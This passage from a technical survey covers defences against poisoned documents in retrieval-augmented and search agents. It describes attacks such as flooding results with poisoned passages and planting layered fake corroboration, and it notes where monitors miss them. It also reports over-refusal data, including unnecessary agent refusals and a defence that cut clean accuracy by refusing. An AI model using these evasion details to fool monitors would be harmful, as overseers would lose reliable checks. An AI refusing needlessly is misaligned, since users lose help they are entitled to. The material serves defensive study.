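Its scores also depend on the model's writing style. Clean answers from Llama 3.3 averaged about 0.83, while those from Qwen 3.5 averaged 0.64 because Qwen's heavier hedging made its answers look less well supported. With the standard threshold, the agent flagged about a quarter of Qwen's clean cases. An operator who changes models therefore has to recalibrate this check too, even though it doesn't use the model's probabilities.

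### Predict whether a passage will help

A model's past mistakes can also help identify passages likely to mislead it. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) train a small model to predict how useful a passage will be to a particular larger model.

To create the training data, they have the larger model answer each question from one retrieved passage at a time. They then score the passage as

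usefulness = (a + e)/2

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and e measures how well the passage supports the answer, from 0 to 1. The small model learns to predict this score from the question and passage alone. When the system is running, it scores each retrieved passage and uses the highest score as its confidence in the final answer.

For example, one question is who sings "Does He Love Me" with Reba. A passage about the duet names Linda Davis and leads the larger model to the right answer. Two passages about Reba McEntire's other duets lead it to the wrong singers, and the small model gives both passages low scores.

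The table compares this method with two uncertainty estimates for Gemma 2 9B. The figures are AUROCs for detecting wrong answers.

| Questions | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Predicted usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| SQuAD | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| PopQA | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| RefuNQ | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

The advantage was largest on RefuNQ, where some questions ask about things that do not exist. Language models often answer such questions confidently, but the small model could apparently detect that none of the passages would help. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were more mixed. On TriviaQA, predicted usefulness scored 0.78, while having Llama judge its own answer scored 0.88.

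The method takes little compute to run, with only five calls to a small model for five passages. Training it requires questions with known answers. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained a separate predictor for each larger model and for each dataset except RefuNQ. The predictors performed worse on datasets they were not trained on.

This method is poorly suited to detecting false pages, however. It uses the highest score among the passages as its confidence, so adding the Orison review could only raise confidence or leave it unchanged. The predictor also learned from ordinary Wikipedia passages, where a direct answer to the question is usually correct, so it might well rate the review as the most useful result. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata add that questions requiring several passages may need a different way of combining the scores.

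### Compare the model's certainty with the evidence

Low uncertainty is reasonable when the search results agree, but suspicious when they disagree. *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for search agents based on this idea. The monitor still uses the model's entropy, but does not assume that low entropy means the answer is safe.

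After each search, the monitor groups the top five documents by similarity of meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. It also computes the average token entropy of the model's reasoning. From steps in past successful runs, it fits a straight line that predicts the model's entropy from the entropy of the documents:

expected model entropy = a × document entropy + b

It flags a step if the model's actual entropy is more than two standard deviations from the line. A value far above the line means the model is unsure despite clear evidence, and one far below means it is confident despite mixed evidence.

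For illustration, suppose the slope a is 0.5, the constant b is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the monitor flags differences larger than 0.2. Suppose also that the monitor groups documents by the supplier they favour.

| Search results | Document entropy | Expected model entropy | Actual model entropy | Difference | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 favour Brindle, 2 favour Orison | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.50 | −0.04 | No |
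| 3 favour Brindle, 2 favour Orison | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.20 | −0.34 | Yes |
| 5 favour Orison | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.05 | No |

In the second row, the model has settled on an answer even though its sources disagree, so the monitor flags the step. An ordinary uncertainty threshold would have passed it. In the last row, the documents are all false but agree with each other, so the model's confidence looks justified. For this reason, the monitor would have missed the Apollo-9 campaign, at least until pages exposing the hoax appeared.

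The example also assumes that each group supports a different answer, but documents can be similar in meaning and still disagree. Two delivery reports that differ only in the supplier's name would probably fall into one group, which would hide the conflict. A shipment record and a certificate list could fall into different groups even if both support Brindle.

The complete system raised Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions from 51% to 62% and added only 4% to the running time. Much of this gain comes from a second component, a language model that reviews flagged steps using examples from past runs. When the researchers flagged steps using the model's own entropy without document entropy, accuracy was 57%. The difference of five questions is small, but two other models also did slightly worse without document entropy. The study did not test planted documents, and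 the monitor needs access to token probabilities.

### When poisoned passages fill the results

Retrieval scores can also reveal a planted passage. If an attacker writes a passage to match one question closely, it may score much higher than the genuine results. Two of the detectors that Dahal and Xiong tested check for large differences among the scores of the five retrieved passages. These detectors need only the scores, so they can stop the system before the model reads anything.

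The score-gap detector caught 59 of 60 HotpotQA outputs containing the attacker's answer when there was one poisoned passage per question. With five poisoned passages, it caught none of 96 on HotpotQA and 1 of 92 on Natural Questions. All five passages that the retriever returned for each HotpotQA question were then poisoned and matched the question well, so there was no longer an unusual gap between their scores. The two detectors' AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.46. Even with a looser threshold, set for a nominal false alarm rate of 20%, none of the six detectors in the study caught more than 4 of the 96 HotpotQA outputs.

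A method that relies on a majority has the same difficulty. *Certifiably Robust RAG Against Retrieval Corruption* introduced RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Dahal and Xiong adapted its keyword version and tested it on HotpotQA with five poisoned passages and no genuine ones left to outvote them. The attacker's answer appeared in 91 of 100 outputs, compared with 96 without a defence.

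TrustRAG, which also weighs passages against the model's own knowledge, did better when there were more poisoned passages. It reduced the number of HotpotQA outputs containing the attacker's answer from 96 to 32 when there were five poisoned passages, but the number stayed at 60 when there was one. The score-gap detector and TrustRAG therefore have opposite weaknesses, so using them together is worth considering.

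Dahal and Xiong also tried planting passages that support a false answer only when combined with a genuine one. This could defeat any check that looks at each passage separately, but it rarely worked. Llama 3 8B gave the attacker's answer to 27 of 311 HotpotQA questions, and only 7 of those answers required both passages. There were no such cases with a 70-billion-parameter model.

### Errors that a defence introduces

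Dahal and Xiong's four-way comparison also shows where a defence makes answers worse. The table shows how many of 100 HotpotQA outputs contained the attacker's answer.

| Passages | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| One poisoned | 60 | 60 |

Poisoning raises the count by 43 without TrustRAG and by 31 with it. The increase is 12 points smaller only because the clean result is worse with TrustRAG; the poisoned result is unchanged. Reporting only the increases could therefore give the false impression that TrustRAG had reduced the effect of the attack.

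However, these counts again include answers that reject the attacker's claim. Dahal and Xiong got quite different results when they had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer endorsed the claim. The table shows endorsements per 100 questions with one poisoned passage.

| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 42 |
| Keyword voting | 34 | 20 |
| Prompt urging caution | 61 | 55 |
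| TrustRAG | 11 | 7 |

By this measure, TrustRAG is the best of the three defences on both datasets. Counting mentions had put keyword voting slightly ahead on Natural Questions, where 42 of its outputs contained the attacker's answer, compared with 46 of TrustRAG's. The scoring rule can therefore change which defence an operator would choose.

The prompt to be careful with unreliable evidence led Llama 3 8B to endorse more false claims. Similar prompts had helped GPT-5.4 in *DRNOISE*, but GPT-5.4 is a much stronger model, and the most successful of those prompts described the trap. Operators should not assume that a warning in the prompt is harmless.

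The judge was an imperfect measure. In a check of 95 answers, it agreed with human reviewers on 64, disagreed on 5 and was uncertain about 26. It was uncertain more often about whether TrustRAG's answers to clean questions were correct, giving no verdict on 147 of 200 for HotpotQA. TrustRAG may have reduced endorsements partly by making the model's answers vaguer, so it remains unclear how much worse it makes answers for ordinary users.

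### Combining checks

Running several checks and warning if any of them fires catches more attacks, but false alarms add up across checks just as they do across retrievals. Four independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, have a combined rate of 18.5%. To bring that down to 5%, an operator would have to lower each check's rate to about 1.3%, which would make each one miss more attacks.

The benefit also depends on whether the checks miss different pages. A score-gap detector works best with a single poisoned passage and TrustRAG works best with many, so they complement each other. Adding GMTP to the *Trustworthy RAG* agent would do little about the Orison review, because the review contains neither strange words nor commands. To catch it, a system would have to extract the review's specific claims, such as Orison's on-time deliveries in March, and check them against the shipment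 records.

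## Decide what the agent does after a warning

If the software flags the Orison review, the agent can drop the review, look for independent evidence, show the user both answers, decline to answer, or hand the question to a person. Any of these can prevent an error if the review is false. But when poisoning is rare, most warnings are false alarms, so the chosen action must also do little damage to answers that were already right.

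### Drop the document

Dropping a document takes almost no computation, but it can remove evidence the agent needs. Choudhary and colleagues' attention filter removed at least one passage from 24% of harmless sets on average. Accuracy fell by only 4 to 6 points, because the remaining passages usually supported the same answer. If both figures describe the same runs, between a sixth and a quarter of the altered sets lost a correct answer. Accuracy would fall further for an agent with only one good source.

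Kumar and Sahaym use a rule that sets the threshold for dropping a document from the costs of the two possible mistakes. If admitting a poisoned document is ρ times as harmful as blocking a harmless one, and the document has a probability p of being poisoned, blocking it pays when

p > 1/(1 + ρ)

If ρ is 9, the threshold is 10%. In the earlier example where 1 document in 1,000 was poisoned, about 1.2% of warnings were correct, so dropping every flagged document would be worthwhile only if ρ were above 83. The rule also requires the detector's scores to be realistic probabilities. In 12 of Kumar and Sahaym's 26 test settings, setting the threshold from costs changed no decisions. If a detector scores nearly every document close to 0 or 1, almost any threshold selects the same documents.

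### Look for independent evidence

A second page is useful only if its information does not come from the first. *LaunderBench* (2026), a test of research agents, distinguishes testimony from hearsay. Testimony comes from a source that established the fact directly, such as a clerk who recorded a delivery time. Hearsay has passed through someone who did not, so ten blogs that repeat the Orison review are no better evidence than one. Under the benchmark's rules, an agent may assert a fact if it has direct or verified evidence, must attribute a first-hand report to its source, and must hedge anything relayed or unverified.

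Asking more agents does not necessarily help either. Kawada and Kellis point out that when three agents share a model family, a document collection or an upstream tool, their replies may provide much less independent information than they appear to.

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a cautionary prompt makes agents look for independent evidence. Its benchmark, HAE-GEO, resembles the Apollo-9 deception. It contains 72,039 real web pages and 154 invented brands in eight product categories, such as sunscreen and power banks. Ten agents answered the same 120 queries, half of which were requests for recommendations or comparisons and half requests to verify a claim. A search returned only titles, addresses and dates, so an agent had to open a page to read it. Each agent had at most ten rounds.

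All three levels of the attack used the same false claim about each brand and the same number of poisoned pages (770), but they presented the claim differently. At the first level, a personal or community post simply promoted the brand. At the second, the claim appeared in a plausible guide, ranking or review. At the third, ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback seemed to support it. Early versions of the third level used words like "official" and "certified" so often that agents treated the pages as suspicious. The researchers then used fewer of these words and spread the support across different kinds of page.

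The cautionary prompt told agents to be wary of unfamiliar brands, check important claims against independent sources, look out for false corroboration and admit uncertainty. The table covers only runs in which the agent saw the invented brand. The standard-prompt figures are averages of the ten agents' rates.

| Level | Endorsed the brand, standard prompt (%) | Endorsed the brand, cautionary prompt (%) | Verified independently, cautionary prompt (%) | Recovered, cautionary prompt |
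|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct promotion | 43 | 28.6 | 17.1 | 9 of 11 |
| Inside a guide, ranking or review | 48 | 36.3 | 17.1 | 6 of 9 |
| Apparent support from several sources | 51 | 38.6 | 17.2 | 2 of 3 |

With the standard prompt, agents independently verified the brand in about 2% of runs. Verification required searching for evidence about that brand and then opening a new page that was not part of the attack. The cautionary prompt raised this rate to 17% at every level, but endorsement still rose by 10 points from the first level to the third. Less frequent checking therefore does not explain why the better-supported claims succeeded more often.

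The prompt seems to have worked mostly by making agents more wary. At the first level, they declined to endorse the brand in 71% of runs but independently verified it in only 17%.

The last column of the table counts runs in which the agent visibly accepted the brand, then verified it independently, and did not endorse it in the end. The corresponding rates are 81.8%, 66.7% and 66.7%, but the samples are tiny. The highest level had only three such runs, so one different result would change 67% to 33% or 100%. With the standard prompt, there were only two such runs per level. The researchers also could not measure recovery for GPT-5.6-sol, because its logs contained no text written before the final answer.

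On average, the cautionary prompt added 1.82 tool calls per query and increased token use by 24.5%. The extra calls ranged from 0.70 for GLM-4.7-Flash to 3.29 for MiniMax-M3. Token use rose by 52.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 8.6% for GLM-5.2. The benefit also varied by model. Kimi-K3's endorsement rate at the third level fell from 35.9% to 18.8%, while GPT-5.6-sol's fell only from 46.8% to 42.9%.

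The prompt had little effect on the usefulness of answers to clean queries, which a judge model rated at about 1.42 out of 2 on average with either prompt. The main drawback of a false alarm that leads to more checking is therefore the extra time and computation. When poisoned pages were present, usefulness fell for all ten agents, by 0.01 to 0.27 points.

Cautious wording was a poor sign that an agent had recognised the deception. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.6-sol scored 1.92 out of 2 for matching its confidence to the evidence but only 1.09 for recognising the poisoned evidence. Bi and colleagues tested explicit reasoning on two models, and it helped both. With the cautionary prompt, it lowered endorsement from 30.1% to 21.3% for Kimi-K3 and from 43.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3.8-27B.

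### Get past repeated copies

An agent that searches again may just find more copies of the same claim. In *ECHOSPEC*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) measured this on 1,114 questions that each required facts from several Wikipedia passages. They left the original evidence in place and added one, three or eight paraphrased copies of a false claim. Each search returned three passages, and the agents could search up to four times.

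Across several open models, one copy of a false passage overturned 29% to 48% of the answers the models got right without it, and eight copies overturned most of them. Search-R1, a published search agent that its developers trained with rewards for correct answers, did worse than the model it was built from. With eight copies, its average number of searches fell from 2.49 to about 1.9. Copies of a true passage reduced the number by the same amount, which suggests that the agent stops searching as soon as a passage states an answer.

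The main difficulty was finding the original source. With eight copies, agents that retrieved the source switched to the false answer in 25–34% of cases, compared with 70–85% for agents that did not. Some of this gap may be because the source was easier to find for easier questions. But among agents that found the source, eight copies were no more persuasive than one. The extra copies caused harm by filling the search results, which cut the share of runs that reached the source from 53–72% with one copy to 20–31% with eight.

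EchoSpec trains the agent to keep searching. A larger model is given hints about which articles lead to the answer and produces example searches. The agent learns from these examples with the hints removed, then practises in altered versions of Wikipedia, some with copies of a true claim, some with copies of a false one, and some with the original source deleted. The true and false copies differ only in the answer, so the agent cannot learn to spot falsehoods by their style. The agent earns a full reward for a correct answer only if it has retrieved the original source, and for declining to answer only if that source is missing.

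The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B with eight false copies. TrustRAG is the filter for similar documents described earlier.

| Agent | Switched from a right answer to the false one (%) | Reached the source (%) | Answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 58.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| TrustRAG | 22.8 | 11.4 | 9.4 |
| EchoSpec | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| EchoSpec and TrustRAG | 12.8 | 29.4 | 19.0 |

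TrustRAG stopped more of the switches, but EchoSpec found the source more than twice as often. TrustRAG also discards copies of true claims. With eight true copies, it lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 51.7% to 25.1% on one test set and from 42.5% to 20.8% on the other. Requiring more searches was less effective than training. Forcing Search-R1 to take at least three turns only reduced switching from 69.1% to 55.5% of cases.

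EchoSpec's improvement depended partly on which model wrote the copies. The trained agent switched in 19.0% of cases when the copies came from the model that had written its training examples, and in 38.8% when they came from a different model. Even with both training and the filter, the agent answered only about one question in five correctly.

### Make sure the correction reaches the answer

An agent may find the right page and still not correct its answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and put its wrong answers back into the conversation. An agent that has accepted the Orison review is in a similar position, because "Orison" is already in its history.

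In the first test, the researchers gave four open models passages that contained the right answer. When a confident statement of the wrong answer came first, Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%, while the other three models lost at most two percentage points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40.3% and gpt-oss's fell from 94.9% to 82.4%. On most of the questions that gpt-oss no longer answered correctly, it refused to answer rather than repeating the error.

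In the second test, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron searched for themselves on about 25 questions each. Correction broke down at three points:

- **Opening the page.** The researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results. Even so, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs.
- **Using the passage.** They then placed the decisive passage directly in the model's input. Compared with an irrelevant passage, this raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 but only 22.4 for Nemotron.
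- **Finishing.** Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start in 51 runs. In 19 of them, it searched until it reached the limit of 20 rounds and then returned no answer.

When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the share of answer-bearing documents that the agents found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points, with an interval from −5.0 to 6.0. After a warning, the software may therefore do better to open the most important source itself, put the relevant passage in the input, leave out the suspect answer and require a final answer after a few more searches. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* tested some of these steps separately, but not the whole procedure.

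### Show both answers

If the agent cannot establish which source is right, it can report both. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) argues that any fixed rule for choosing between a document and the model's memory will fail in some settings. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and declining to answer scores 0. Always following the document scores 0.8 on average if 90% of documents are right, but −0.5 if only 25% are, while always declining scores 0 in both cases. The best rule therefore depends on how often documents are right in a particular setting, which the agent cannot tell from the disagreement alone.

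Pham and Tran tested this on AdaCAD, a method that relies more on a document the more that document changes the model's predictions. With wrong documents, the measure of change averaged 0.375 when the model's own answer was right and 0.367 when it was wrong, so it could not be used to decide whether to trust the model or the document. On questions the model could answer from memory, it answered incorrectly for 70% of the wrong documents with AdaCAD and 20% without it.

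Their own system keeps the two sides apart. The model first writes down what it knows, over six runs, and a small trained model estimates how reliable each note is. The system then states what the document says, what the model knows and how they relate. If the user needs a single answer, the system adjusts the odds of the document's answer for π, the share of documents expected to be right:

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

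π₀, the share in the training data, was 25%. If the document's answer starts with a probability of 50%, that probability rises to 90% when π is 75% and falls to 25% when π is 10%. The system gives an answer only if that answer's probability is above 50%.

On Pham and Tran's benchmark, Qwen3.5 scored 45.3, measured as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, compared with 29.4 for the best alternative. On an outside test where 89% of documents contained altered facts, Llama 3.1 8B was wrong more often than right, scoring −29.1. On questions about housing law, which Qwen3.5 mostly got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0 and ordinary reading scored 11.4. The system took 5 to 6 seconds per question.

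After a false alarm, showing both answers makes the user choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Pham and Tran scored only single final answers, so their results do not show how well users would choose. For the question about new staff in Hong Kong, the model may not have a second answer.

### Decline to answer

Declining makes sense when a wrong answer would cost more than a right one is worth. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs λ and declining scores 0, answering pays when the probability of being right is above

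λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 90% when λ is 9. Yang and colleagues trained EchoSpec with λ at 0.1, which sets the threshold at 9%. Ordinary training on correct answers treats a wrong answer and a refusal as equally bad, so guessing is always the better choice. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B that way, it declined between 3% and 14% of the questions whose source they had deleted, down from 47%. EchoSpec declined 37.6% of these questions, but also 27.8% of those whose source was still available.

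In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to say "I don't know" more selectively. The agent attempts each question eight times, and a refusal earns a reward of 0.5 only if none of the attempts is correct. To stop the agent from refusing whenever a question looks hard, the training mostly withholds this reward until accuracy levels off. It also withholds the reward when the attempts give many different answers, a sign that the agent is still exploring. In a test that rewarded a smaller model for every refusal, the model refused 53.1% of questions.

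Across four benchmarks, BAPO lowered average accuracy from 51.7% to 50.5% compared with ordinary training, but raised accuracy on the questions the agent chose to answer from 51.7% to 57.8%. The ordinarily trained agent also failed about 77% of the questions that the BAPO agent declined. It answered the other 23% correctly, so those refusals were unnecessary.

Liu and colleagues also used uncertainty estimates to decide when an untrained agent should refuse to answer. Without refusals, about 40% of its answers were right. Refusing the half of the answers with the lowest average log-probability raised accuracy on the rest to 54.8%, but the agent then answered only 27.5% of all questions correctly. The researchers explain that whether an agent can reach an answer depends on what its searches return, which the model's uncertainty may not reflect. The estimate was still somewhat informative,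 since refusing at random would not have improved accuracy on the remaining answers.

A high refusal rate can also make a defence look better than it is. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, combining all the defences reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but the system answered only 20% of queries and got 16.7% right. With filtering at the retrieval stage, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, but the system answered every query and got 85.7% right. The defence that worked by refusing lowered accuracy on clean queries by 58 to 74 points.

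### Hand over to a person

A person can check sources that the agent cannot reach, but needs to see why the agent is unsure. *TRACE* (2026), a system that uses web searches to fill gaps in product catalogues, sends uncertain values to a reviewer with the evidence it collected. It blocks values that fail its checks but publishes both those that pass and those it could not verify. Publishing unverified values would be risky if someone had planted pages about an invented product.

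Sending only a few cases to people limits the review work but can leave most errors in place. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an agent on 60 cases, and the agent judged 39 correctly. Under one rule, a case went to a person if the agent strongly disagreed with a separate classifier. This caught two errors and missed the other 19. The researchers wrote the rule after seeing these cases, so it may do worse on new ones.

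Sending every warning to a person takes a lot of reviewers' time when poisoning is rare. If 1.2% of warnings are right, a reviewer has to read about 84 to find one poisoned document. At five minutes each, that takes seven hours.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let q be the share of warnings that are right, r the share of errors that a check corrects, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a check. Checking after a warning pays when qrL is greater than c, or

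L/c > 1/(qr)

In the earlier example, 60 of 5,055 warnings were right. If verification corrects two-thirds of these errors, checking every warning saves money only when an error costs more than about 126 times as much as a check. That threshold is about $2.50 for an automatic check that costs 2 cents and about $630 for a human review that costs $5.

The result depends heavily on how common poisoning is. The table uses the same detector, which flags 60% of poisoned documents and 5% of harmless ones. The last column gives the share of good answers that even a free check could spoil before it did more harm than good, assuming a spoiled answer is as bad as an uncorrected error.

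| Documents poisoned | Warnings that are right | An error must cost more than | Good answers a free check could spoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 126 checks | 0.8% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 14 checks | 8% |
| 4.3% | 35% | 4.3 checks | 36% |
| 10% | 57% | 2.6 checks | 89% |

These figures assume that every correctly flagged document would otherwise have misled the agent. If the agent would have resisted half of those documents anyway, the required figure doubles, to about 253 checks in the first row. It also doubles if checks correct one in three errors instead of two in three. The two-in-three rate matches the recovery rates at the two harder levels of HAE-GEO, but those come from only 12 runs.

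An operator can also decide after each check whether another check is worthwhile. *Stop or Clarify?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system that compares the risk of stopping with the expected value of one more focused search, and uses completed cases to update its estimates of that value.

According to the last column of the table, extra searching is better than dropping documents when poisoning is rare. The cautionary prompt in HAE-GEO did not change the average usefulness of clean answers. Choudhary and colleagues' filter may have spoiled a sixth to a quarter of the harmless sets it altered. That share is far above the limit at a poisoning rate of 0.1% or 1%, but within it at 4.3%.
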